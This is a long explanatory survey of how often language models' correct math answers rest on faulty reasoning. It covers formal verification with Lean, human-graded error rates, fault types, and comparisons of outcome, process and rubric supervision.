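Before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labeled correct, but found an error in only 27 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed four kinds of failure that usually came from the Lean code. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest remaining categories, and still judged 13 of each 30 sound. Lean's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections, although this comparison depends on a single model judge.

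The labels were useful despite the noise. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 72.8% on the Hard2Verify benchmark, compared with 63.1% for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels. It did worse on ProcessBench, scoring 74.9 against 83.0 for the model trained on human labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't test a model judge's labels for the same proofs, so the improvement on Hard2Verify may partly come from training on proofs rather than short solutions.

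In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write solutions directly in formal notation. Two programs, Isabelle and the logic solver Z3, then labeled 40,000 steps, half of which were incorrect. Because no text had to be translated, the labels contain no translation errors.

Training on this data also improved grading of ordinary explanations. Given one correct and one incorrect step from ProcessBench, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored the correct one higher 77.3% of the time, up from 67.4%. But the model could become too strict. In one solution, it lowered the score of a step for rounding 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding didn't affect the answer.

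### Catching translation errors

Back-translation can expose some translation errors. A model that hasn't seen the original step puts the Lean statement back into words, and the grader compares the two texts. The grader can easily see that "Twice 54 is 108" doesn't match a step that gives 118, but is more likely to overlook a change from real to natural numbers. Back-translation can't help when the explanation is wrong about the problem, since "4 packs and 4 pens make 8 pens" could be translated into Lean and back unchanged.

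In the training method described in *JURY-RL* (2026), a consistency checker compares the text and the formal statement in both directions before a prover starts work. In *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one judge checks whether the Lean statement preserves the problem, and another decides whether a failed proof needs new mathematics or only a repair to the Lean code. The system solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with a 7-billion-parameter model from the K2-Horizon series. Comparing text with a formal statement still depends on a model's judgment, but it is probably easier than deciding whether a step is sound.

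A grader can also request several translations and check whether they agree. Testing in Lean whether two translations are equivalent isn't enough, because any two proved statements are logically equivalent, including 4·4 − 8 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8. Replacing the numbers with variables, as in pn − g and p + n, shows the difference. Agreement is also weak evidence if the translators all tend to make the same correction.

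Some tests need no judge. Zhou and colleagues replaced each theorem's conclusion with "False" and discarded the theorem if Isabelle could still prove it, since its premises must then contradict each other. This test would catch the theorem about 3ˣ = 5 but not "12 = 12". *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports that such a test, together with numerical checks, found mistakes that every model judge had missed. The checks apply only to theorems that a computer can evaluate numerically or that have complete proofs, and the system still includes human review.

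People can check a translation by reading the formal statement and its definitions, without reading the proof. Skipping the proof saves the most work when the proof is long. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation of ten results that OpenAI released in 2026 means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Skipping the proof saves much less when every step has its own theorem, because reading all the theorems may take as long as reading the explanation. If 1,000 problems have 64 solutions each, a person could reasonably check the 1,000 formalized problems, but not every step of the 64,000 solutions.

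OpenAI published its proof about the equations of fluid flow as a paper and as a Lean proof that anyone can check. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, it shows that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. The Lean check certifies that the theorem, as stated in Lean, follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal definitions of a smooth fluid and a singularity match the usual ones. If the definition of a singularity were too loose, the theorem could be true without settling the question mathematicians had asked.

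A theorem can also be correct but narrower than its announcement. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's published claim about fluid flow is narrower than the one it first announced.

A Lean proof does not certify the explanation published with it, which could skip a step or describe one wrongly even if the formal proof is complete. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that goes beyond Yuen's 2016 theorem. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists, but expects to need some time to digest the argument.

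## How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning

Most measurements of faulty reasoning behind correct answers come from people who checked language models' solutions for faults. The reported shares range from about 3% to 100%, depending on the model, the problems and what the readers counted as a fault. Unless noted otherwise, percentages below are shares of the solutions with correct final answers. Some papers call such a share the trace error rate.

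### Harder problems, more faults

ProcessBench, the benchmark in which experts marked the first wrong step, includes 1,700 solutions with correct final answers. Twelve Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote them.

| Problems | Correct final answers | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
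| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues found that errors became more common for every model as problems got harder, and that no model had a notably higher error rate than the others. The increase with difficulty fits the earlier calculation, in which faulty solutions make up a larger share of those with matching answers when fewer attempts are sound.

The true shares may be higher, because the benchmark's selection rule probably removed more faulty solutions than sound ones. A solution stayed in only if three annotators gave it the same label. They had to pick the same step to agree that a solution was faulty, but only had to find no error to agree that it was sound.

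Wang and colleagues found the same trend with a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B. It wrote 256 solutions to each of 100 problems from MATH, 90 from the AIME and 100 from Omni-MATH. A second model picked the best solution to each problem, and annotators read the selected solutions that had correct answers. They counted a solution as faulty if it skipped an essential step, used invalid logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. Across the study, most of the faulty solutions contained logical errors.

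Faulty solutions were on average 63% longer than all the solutions with correct answers on MATH, and 45% longer on Omni-MATH. Length doesn't fully explain the trend, because faulty solutions were much more common on Omni-MATH than on the AIME, even though they were shorter. More likely, the harder problems in each set need longer solutions and also cause more faults.

Specialized training seemed to matter more than size. On the AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share of faulty solutions than Llama-3.1-70B, a general model almost 50 times as large. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

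The study found that two small models reached some of their correct AIME answers through faulty reasoning. The share was 16.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and 25.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero, which its developers trained by rewarding only correct final answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this reward may explain the higher share. But with 90 problems, the percentages correspond to 4 of 25 correct answers and 7 of 27, so the difference could easily be chance.

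Unlike the preprint, the published version of the study includes a small test of a model that writes long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 69 of the AIME problems, and annotators found errors in only 2 of the solutions (3%). They read only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. In both flawed solutions, that reasoning was correct and the error was in the write-up. Many write-ups left out so much that the annotators had trouble checking them. If they had counted these omissions as skipped steps, the share of solutions with errors would have been much higher.

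A third set of human labels comes from Yuan, Mang and colleagues, whose paper *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* introduced the rubric model described earlier. The 859 solutions on which they compared Gemini's verdicts with people's all had correct answers, and two versions of Qwen3-4B wrote them. The human labels work out to these shares:

| Problems | Correct final answers | Faulty | Share |
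|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

The AMC is easier than the AIME, so the share doesn't follow difficulty exactly. The AIME figure is the least certain because it comes from only 71 solutions to at most 30 problems.

### Six ways to reach the right answer

Yuan and colleagues also studied how faulty reasoning reaches a correct answer. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from a version of Qwen3-4B trained with a reward for correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of fault types, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics used it to classify the solutions. They could also describe faults that weren't on the list. The final list has six types, which cover 131 faulty solutions.

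| Type | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when the solution happens to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that n² + n is always even |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing x = 1003 after several confused steps that don't lead to it |
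| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest possible area happens to come from an equilateral one |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x |

Some faulty reasoning is easier to repair than others. The argument that n² + n is always even needs only one more sentence: n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive integers is always even. Canceling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but this reasoning can't be repaired because the method is wrong, and would also turn 16/65 into 1/5.

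In one of the solutions, a coincidence hides a serious misunderstanding. The problem describes a point that is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2 and then reflected in the y-axis, with this sequence performed six times in total. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

Going back one round requires undoing all three operations. The model treated each operation as a whole round, so it undid only six operations, which make up two rounds, when it should have undone six rounds. It still gave the correct starting point, (−7, −1). One round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and another takes it back to (x, y), so undoing any even number of rounds gives the same answer. With seven rounds, the model's method would have given (7, −1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

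### Did the model remember the answer?

Miracle steps are hard to explain because the written reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the problems and answers were in the model's training data, and that the model had memorized the answers but failed to derive them.

To test this, they had the model give a final answer without any reasoning, using beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs, to collect 64 candidates per problem. The correct answer was among the candidates in 33% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. It was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of fault.

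Memorization is a plausible explanation because all four datasets were public before Qwen3's release in 2025, and an earlier Qwen model could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory. Random guessing can't explain the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time, far below the 33% or more in the probe.

But the model could find the answer in other ways. It may solve an easy problem without writing anything down, or narrow the answer to a few likely values, such as small whole numbers. It could also make a rough estimate and pick a nearby round number. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge such alternatives and describe the link with memorization as a correlation.

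The difference between 83% and 63% is also weak evidence. Only 21 solutions had miracle steps, so 20 percentage points is about four solutions. And the comparison is only with other faulty solutions. If the correct answer were among the candidates just as often for problems the model solved soundly, the probe might mainly measure how easy an answer is to guess. Problems published after the model's training would make a better test, since it couldn't have memorized their answers.

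### Stronger models on selected problems

Yuan and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and people checked the solutions that had correct answers.

| Model | Correct final answers | Faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

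The team chose problems that invite faulty solutions, so these rates are not general. On each problem, the 4-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always through faulty reasoning. The results show that stronger models can also reach correct answers to such problems through faulty reasoning, but not how often this happens on a normal test. The samples are small, and o4-mini's brief solutions were hard to check, which may have raised its rate.

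One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

The only answer is a = 1/2 and b = 1. A sound solution uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three brackets are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab). These bounds multiply to 32ab, so the equation holds only if every bracket equals its bound, which requires 2a = 1 and b = 1.

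Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and o4-mini all answered correctly, but their reasoning was faulty. Claude found the pair by trial, tried some other values without success and declared it the only one. GPT-5 ignored the possibility that a denominator could be zero, and o4-mini made an error in a substitution. Claude's solution lacks the main part of the argument, since a few failed attempts can't rule out the infinitely many remaining pairs. GPT-5's omission may be much easier to repair.

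### Inequalities: easy to guess, hard to prove

Inequality problems often have answers that a few examples suggest. Suppose a problem asks for the largest constant C such that

a + b ≥ C√(ab)

for all positive a and b. Setting a and b to 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C can't be more than 2. The answer is indeed 2, but this example doesn't prove that the inequality holds for all other values. In the terms of the earlier formula, c is high, because an attempt without a proof has a good chance of reaching the right answer.

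In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark with 200 inequality problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, written by medalists. About half require finding a constant, and the rest require identifying the relation, such as ≥ or <, between two expressions. They prompted the models to give clear, rigorous and logically sound steps.

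Five model judges graded each solution. One checked the final answer, and the other four looked for missing steps, improper rounding, miscalculations and conclusions drawn from a few examples. A solution counted as fully correct only if all five accepted it. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct final answer | Fully correct | Faulty share of correct answers |
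|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 90% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

Ranking the models by final answers would put Grok 3 mini first and o3 last, even though o3 wrote the most fully correct solutions. This is probably partly because each reasoning model could use only 10,000 tokens. Under this limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of problems correctly, presumably because it often ran out of tokens before finishing. With a higher limit, o3's share of fully correct solutions rose to about 31%, while o1's stayed at 8%.

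Missing steps were the most common fault. Across all models' solutions, including those with wrong answers, 85% had a logical gap and 60% generalized from examples. Only 7% contained a miscalculation, so a grader that checked only the arithmetic would have accepted most of the faulty solutions.

The judges also make errors. On 80 solutions that people had labeled, three of the four step judges agreed with the labels at least 91% of the time, but the one for miscalculations agreed only 71% of the time. A solution fails if any one judge rejects it, so false alarms add up. If each of the four wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail, which is far too few to explain faulty shares of around 90%.

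### Contests graded on full proofs

In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven people grade solutions to 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 IMO shortlists, which list the candidate problems for each competition. Each grader was a former national olympiad medalist, held a relevant doctorate, or was working toward one. The graders accepted a solution only if it addressed the whole problem and had no significant errors.

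Most of the problems ask for a proof, but some also have a final answer. The table covers only those.

| Model | Correct final answer | Fully correct solutions among these |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

Between 86% and 100% of the solutions with correct answers were therefore flawed. The percentages may come from very small samples, since 12.5% could be 1 solution out of 8 and 14.3% could be 2 out of 14. But on the full set of 455 problems, no model had more than 3.8% of its solutions accepted.

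A typical failure is to find the right answer without ruling out others. One problem asks for all functions f such that

f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y)

for all real x and y. The model tries f(x) = kx, sees that it works and gives it as the answer. This is the correct family of functions, but the difficult part of the problem is to show that there are no others. The most common fault for four of the five models was to cite theorems or facts that don't exist.

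Later models did much better on easier problems. *The Open Proof Corpus*, by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), contains 5,062 solutions by six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. The 13 judges who graded them had taken part in the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. One part uses 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that normally grades only final answers. The models wrote full solutions to these problems, and the judges read only the solutions with correct final answers.

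When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. So two models with similar final-answer scores could differ considerably in how often they can justify their answers.

These losses may be slightly too high because models could try again after a wrong final answer, which gave faulty reasoning more chances to reach the correct one. They may also be slightly too low because judges sometimes missed errors. About 10% of the proofs in the corpus had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

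The two studies differ too much for a comparison of their results to measure progress. IMO shortlist problems are much harder than typical final-answer problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges detailed rules about which omissions to accept.

### What counts as a fault

All these studies count invalid logic as a fault, but they differ on smaller defects. Yuan and colleagues counted even slips that didn't affect the answer. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor slips, and Mahdavi and colleagues counted calculation mistakes only if they undermined the conclusion. Dekoninck and colleagues limited how many mistakes and omissions an acceptable proof could have.

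Such rules still leave a lot to the grader's judgment. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model needs the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.85, but the model writes 3.32. The whole-number part is 3 either way, so the answer is correct. The annotators counted this as a calculation error, though they could ignore minor errors that don't affect the final answer. When the final answer is correct, no error has changed it, so whether an error counts depends on whether the annotator considers it minor.

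A stricter standard can penalize a solution for extra work. Another model gave a sound solution to the moving-point problem by showing that two rounds return any point to where it started. It then checked its answer by going through the six rounds and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The solution didn't depend on this check, but Yuan and colleagues use the error as an example of a minor flaw that becomes more common when a model writes more detailed solutions.

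The grading standard can change the measured rate considerably. Of the 131 faulty solutions in their classification, 15 had slips that didn't matter and 34 had neglected preconditions. A lenient grader who excused both would count only 82, or 37% fewer. But neglecting a precondition can make a solution wrong. If a solution divides x² = 2x by x, it finds x = 2 and loses x = 0. The step is valid if the problem says that x is positive, even if the solution doesn't mention it, but invalid if the problem allows any number.

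Whether an unproved guess is a fault depends on the task. One of the 32 selected problems describes a triangle of numbers and asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023. The solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet used the fact that a value was the same for rows 1 and 21 to conclude, without proof, that the pattern repeats. The pattern does repeat, because the sum of row n is 2ⁿ − n, whose last digit repeats every 20 rows. Competitions such as the AMC and AIME grade only the answer, so a contestant who trusted the pattern would get full credit, but an olympiad judge would deduct points for the missing proof.

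Whether a missing proof counts as a fault depends partly on the prompt. Sheng and colleagues asked for rigorous steps, and Dekoninck and colleagues asked for full solutions, so a model that left out a proof did not follow the prompt. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues asked only for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. A guess labeled as such could be a reasonable response to that prompt, but presenting it as proved would still be wrong.

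Some faults depend on how one reads the problem. Another of the 32 problems, about two rectangles, says that points D, E, C and F lie on one line. According to Yuan and colleagues, all the models' solutions failed to account for the possibility that the points are in a different order. Many readers would assume that the problem lists them in order, and on that reading the omission is not a fault.

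Skipped steps are hardest to judge with reasoning models, because the grader may see only a summary of the reasoning. A step missing from the summary may still have been part of how the model solved the problem. The omission still matters if people will use the solution as a proof. To find out whether the model guessed, the grader also needs to see the reasoning that came before the summary.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

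The standards differ, so the best evidence of progress comes from comparing models that the same team graded on the same problems. In 2025, newer models usually had a smaller share of faulty solutions. On the inequalities, the share fell from 87% for o1 to 43% for o3, although the token limit may have affected which problems o3 finished. On the 32 selected problems, GPT-5 had the lowest share of the four models.

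Increasing model size alone seems to help less. Sheng and colleagues found that larger models answered more of the inequality problems correctly, but that the share of fully correct solutions barely rose. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning grew with model size. For mathematics, the paper relies on Mahdavi and colleagues' results, which come from models that were more than a year old by then.

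None of the models in these hand-graded tests dates from 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. Models have since become much better at proofs. For instance, the system that solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO produced proofs that Lean could check. On the problems used in 2025, far fewer of current models' correct answers would probably rest on faulty reasoning. The share could still be high on problems that are hard for current models, where sound attempts are again rare.

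## What models learn from each kind of supervision

Process supervision trains a model on reasoning steps, either by having it imitate written rationales or by using labels on the steps of its own solutions. Outcome supervision trains it only on whether its final answers are right. Outcome data costs much less to collect because each problem needs only one answer, but this training rewards a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning as much as a sound one.

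### Searching for missing equations

The Math23K dataset has an equation for each of its 23,162 problems, which makes it convenient for testing outcome supervision. Researchers hide the equations, have a system search for ones that give the reference answers, and train a solver on the equations it finds. They can then compare this solver with one trained on the dataset's own equations.

*Learning by Fixing* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2020) repairs the solver's failed attempts. The system first works backward from the reference answer to find a single symbol change that would make the equation give that answer. Suppose the solver writes 4·4 + 8 for the pens problem, which gives 24. Changing the plus to a minus gives the correct equation, 4·4 − 8 = 8. Changing the multiplication to a subtraction gives 4 − 4 + 8, which also equals 8 but is a false positive. The system uses the solver's probabilities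 to choose which change to try first. If no single change works, it alters a random symbol and tries again, by default up to 50 times. It stores the successful repairs and trains the solver on them.

*A Weakly Supervised Model for Solving Math word Problems* (Chatterjee, Waikar and colleagues, 2021) describes WARM, a system that builds equations one operation at a time and stops as soon as a result equals the reference answer. On the pens problem, it could stop after the first operation, 4 + 4. The search initially found a matching equation for only 14.5% of the Math23K problems. Keeping five candidates at each step raised this to 80.1%, but the system favors the candidate that reaches the answer earliest, so it tends to choose short equations whether or not they make sense. In one problem, Celine takes 6 quizzes in 3 weeks, and the question is how many she will have taken after 7 weeks at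 the same rate. The correct equation is 7·6/3 = 14, but WARM produced 7 + 7, which also equals 14.

A third method, *ComSearch* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2022), covers almost every possible equation by testing one from each group of equivalent equations, such as those that differ only in writing a + b or b + a. With six numbers and the four basic operations, this reduces the number of equations to test from more than 88 million to 793,002.

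The table compares the three methods using the same type of solver, called GTS.

| Method | Problems with a matching equation | Accuracy after training on found equations | Accuracy after training on the dataset's equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Fixing | 80.1% | 59.4% | 74.3% |
| WARM | 80.1% | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| ComSearch | 94.5% | 60.0% | 75.6% |

With a stronger solver, WARM reached 56.0% and ComSearch 60.5%. The teams split the data into training and test problems differently, so the small differences between methods may not be meaningful. All three methods did far better than the 15.8% Hong and colleagues measured for plain trial and error, in which the solver learns only from attempts that happen to reach the correct answer.

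A few annotated equations can make the search much easier. When Chatterjee and colleagues added a small dataset with equations to a larger one without them, the basic version of WARM found matching equations for 92.0% of problems, up from 45.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 45.2% covers only the larger dataset.

### What false equations do to a solver

Hong and colleagues had three people check their solver's equations for 500 test problems. The checkers judged 58.6% right, 40.6% wrong and 0.56% false positives, where a faulty equation gave the correct answer. About 1 in 100 of the solver's correct answers therefore came from a faulty equation.

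The check covered only what the finished solver wrote for new problems, not the equations it had learned from, so false positives may be a bigger problem than they seem here. Liu and colleagues reran Learning by Fixing and compared its training equations with the dataset's own. The training equations were right 83% of the time for problems with two numbers, 54% for those with three (the most common case), and 38% for those with four.

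The two results are compatible. A faulty method that gives the right answer to a training problem will usually fail on a test problem, so bad training equations lead mostly to wrong answers, which are counted in the 40.6% rather than as false positives.

ComSearch found exactly one candidate equation for 17,959 problems, and 81% of these equations were right. A single candidate can be wrong because the search first tries equations that use every number in the problem once, and stops if one gives the known answer. In one problem, a library has 30 books, lends out a fifth of them and then gets 5 back. The correct equation is 30·(1 − 1/5) + 5 = 29, which needs a 1 that the problem doesn't give. ComSearch stopped before trying it because it had already found 30 − (1/5)·5, which also equals 29.

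For another 3,947 problems, the search found several candidates, and only 2.7% of those were right. A solver trained on the single-candidate problems alone reached 57.5% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added the other problems and picked a candidate for each at random, accuracy fell to 56.3%. It rose to 60.0% when they instead had a preliminary solver, trained on the single-candidate problems, choose the most probable candidate, although only about half of its choices were right.

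They also replaced all the equations the search had found with the dataset's equations for the same problems, which raised accuracy by around 10 points. False positives therefore seem to account for most of the 15.6-point gap in the table, and the rest presumably comes from problems for which the search found nothing.

Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, reached a similar conclusion about questions on texts and tables. One of their datasets, DROP, includes questions that require arithmetic on numbers in a paragraph, though they didn't test Math23K. They train a second model to reconstruct the question from a solution, then keep the candidate solution that makes the real question most probable. A question about giving away pens should be easier to recover from 4·4 − 8 than from 4 + 4.

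On DROP, this barely raised the share of exactly correct answers, from 69.1% for the best older method to 69.4%. The solutions improved much more. Shao and colleagues examined 50 questions that their solver and two others had all answered correctly but with different solutions. Their solver's solution was right 58% of the time, compared with 30% and 10% for the others. Measuring only answer accuracy would have missed most of the benefit, as with training on derivations.

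The choice of candidate matters more when there are many. For 10,000 questions about tables, with an average of 1,555 candidate database queries per question, solvers trained with the two older methods wrote the right query less than 14% of the time. Solvers trained with the new method did so about 46% of the time.

### Answers, human solutions and step labels on GSM8K

Of the comparisons on natural-language rationales, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did the most to separate answers from reasoning, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K in several ways. For each of ten resulting systems, people checked 200 solutions with correct final answers.

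Some versions began by imitating the human-written solutions in GSM8K. The others saw only five of them, as examples in a prompt. Most versions then went through rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generated 96 candidates and learned to imitate the selected ones. Uesato and colleagues compared three ways of selecting them:

- Answer match: keep solutions whose final answer is right.
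- Outcome reward model: keep the solution with the highest score from a model trained to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will match.
- Process reward model: choose each step by the score of a model trained on human step labels.

For the step labels, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

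In the table, the trace error rate is the share of solutions with a correct answer that contain at least one wrong step. Two people rated the solutions. The lower end of each range includes only solutions in which both found an error, and the upper end includes those in which either did.

| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then answer match | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
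| Human solutions, then answer match | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples, then answer match | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions, then answer match | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
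| Five examples, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Outcome and process supervision led to similar final-answer error rates. With a majority vote, the rate was 23.5% for the model trained on answer matches and 22.3% for the model trained to imitate human solutions. But the trace error rate was 19.8% for the model trained on answer matches and 11.4% for the one trained on human solutions. Answers require far less annotation, at one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds.

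In their summary, Uesato and colleagues report a trace error rate of 12.4% at best for models trained directly on answer matches, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Their table shows that the 12.4% applies to a model that started from five examples, while a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on answer matches had a rate of only 3.7%. Good examples at the start, combined with a reward model at the end, were apparently enough to keep the steps sound.

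The raters often disagreed, which is another reason for caution. For the 12.4% model, both raters found an error in only about 4 of the 200 solutions, while at least one did in about 46. For the 3.8% model, the figures are about 1 and 14. The difference between the two models therefore depends mostly on errors that only one rater found. For the 3.4% model, the raters never agreed that a solution was faulty. The differences among the five models between 3.4% and 4.4% are far too small to rank them.

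One example shows why raters might disagree. A problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates that he uses 6 masks a day, but then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that one day contains two days. It multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the right answer, 12. Both calculations are correct, so checking them with a calculator would not reveal a mistake. Some raters might treat the wording as a slip of language and others as a reasoning error.

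The outcome reward model was trained only on whether the final answer was right, yet its scores agreed more often with human labels on the steps (85%) than with the answer-based labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the final answer to check it. Using this model instead of answer matches for reinforcement learning cut the trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5% for models that started from five examples.

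They warn that this may not work elsewhere, because on GSM8K wrong steps rarely lead to a correct answer. On olympiad problems, up to half of the solutions with matching answers in the earlier studies were faulty, so many solutions labeled "correct" would contain bad reasoning. A reward model could then learn to give such reasoning high scores.

Models that produced better reasoning steps had no obvious advantage on unfamiliar problems. Every model got 60% to 70% of final answers wrong on pre-algebra problems from MATH, which none of them had trained on, and there was no clear trend by type of supervision.

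### Training on text, programs or both

Process supervision can also use programs. In *MAmmoTH* (2023), Yue, Qu and colleagues trained Llama models on about 260,000 examples from 13 datasets, some with natural-language explanations and some with Python programs. Models trained only on the programs were generally more accurate than those trained only on the explanations, and models trained on both were the most accurate. Part of the difference could come from the problems, since only some of them had both an explanation and a program.

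Gou, Shao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *ToRA* (2023) by training Llama 2 models on equal amounts of data from MATH in three formats: explanations, programs, and a mixture of the two. Programs beat explanations by about 22 percentage points, and the mixture beat programs by about 7 more.

These figures come from models that were weak at arithmetic, which Python does for them. The advantage is probably smaller for current models, since it was only about 5 points when GPT-4 solved GSM8K problems both ways. Programs are most useful for long calculations, such as finding the eigenvalues of a matrix, and for searches through many cases. Explanations are better suited to formal logic, abstract algebra and other problems where no ready-made function handles the main step. At test time, MAmmoTH writes a program first and falls back on an explanation if the program doesn't run. This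 catches programs that crash, but not those that run and compute the wrong thing.

All of these comparisons judge models by their final answers, so they don't show which format teaches a model to reason more soundly. The later finding that models with code often leave out necessary arguments suggests that a ranking by soundness could be different.

### Rewarding the reasoning with rubrics

Most reinforcement learning for math now rewards a model when its answer matches the reference answer. Mang and colleagues tested rewarding the reasoning instead. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same roughly 9,000 problems with the same settings. One copy received the usual reward for matching answers, and the other received the score from the rubric model described earlier.

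They then sampled solutions to 2024 AIME problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the reasoning in the solutions with correct answers. Verified pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has a correct answer and reasoning that passes this check.

| Measure | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024, answers only | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
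| Miracle steps (unexplained jumps to a correct result) | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The first two rows are for the AIME, and the rest count faults across the four test sets. Unexplained jumps fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common as solutions grew longer. Mang and colleagues found that longer solutions were somewhat less likely to pass Gemini's check, so length alone doesn't explain the higher verified scores.

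The AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 62.6% amounts to about 11 problems. The fault counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't correct them. The comparison therefore omits any faults the rubrics overlook, and the real reduction may be smaller than 71%.

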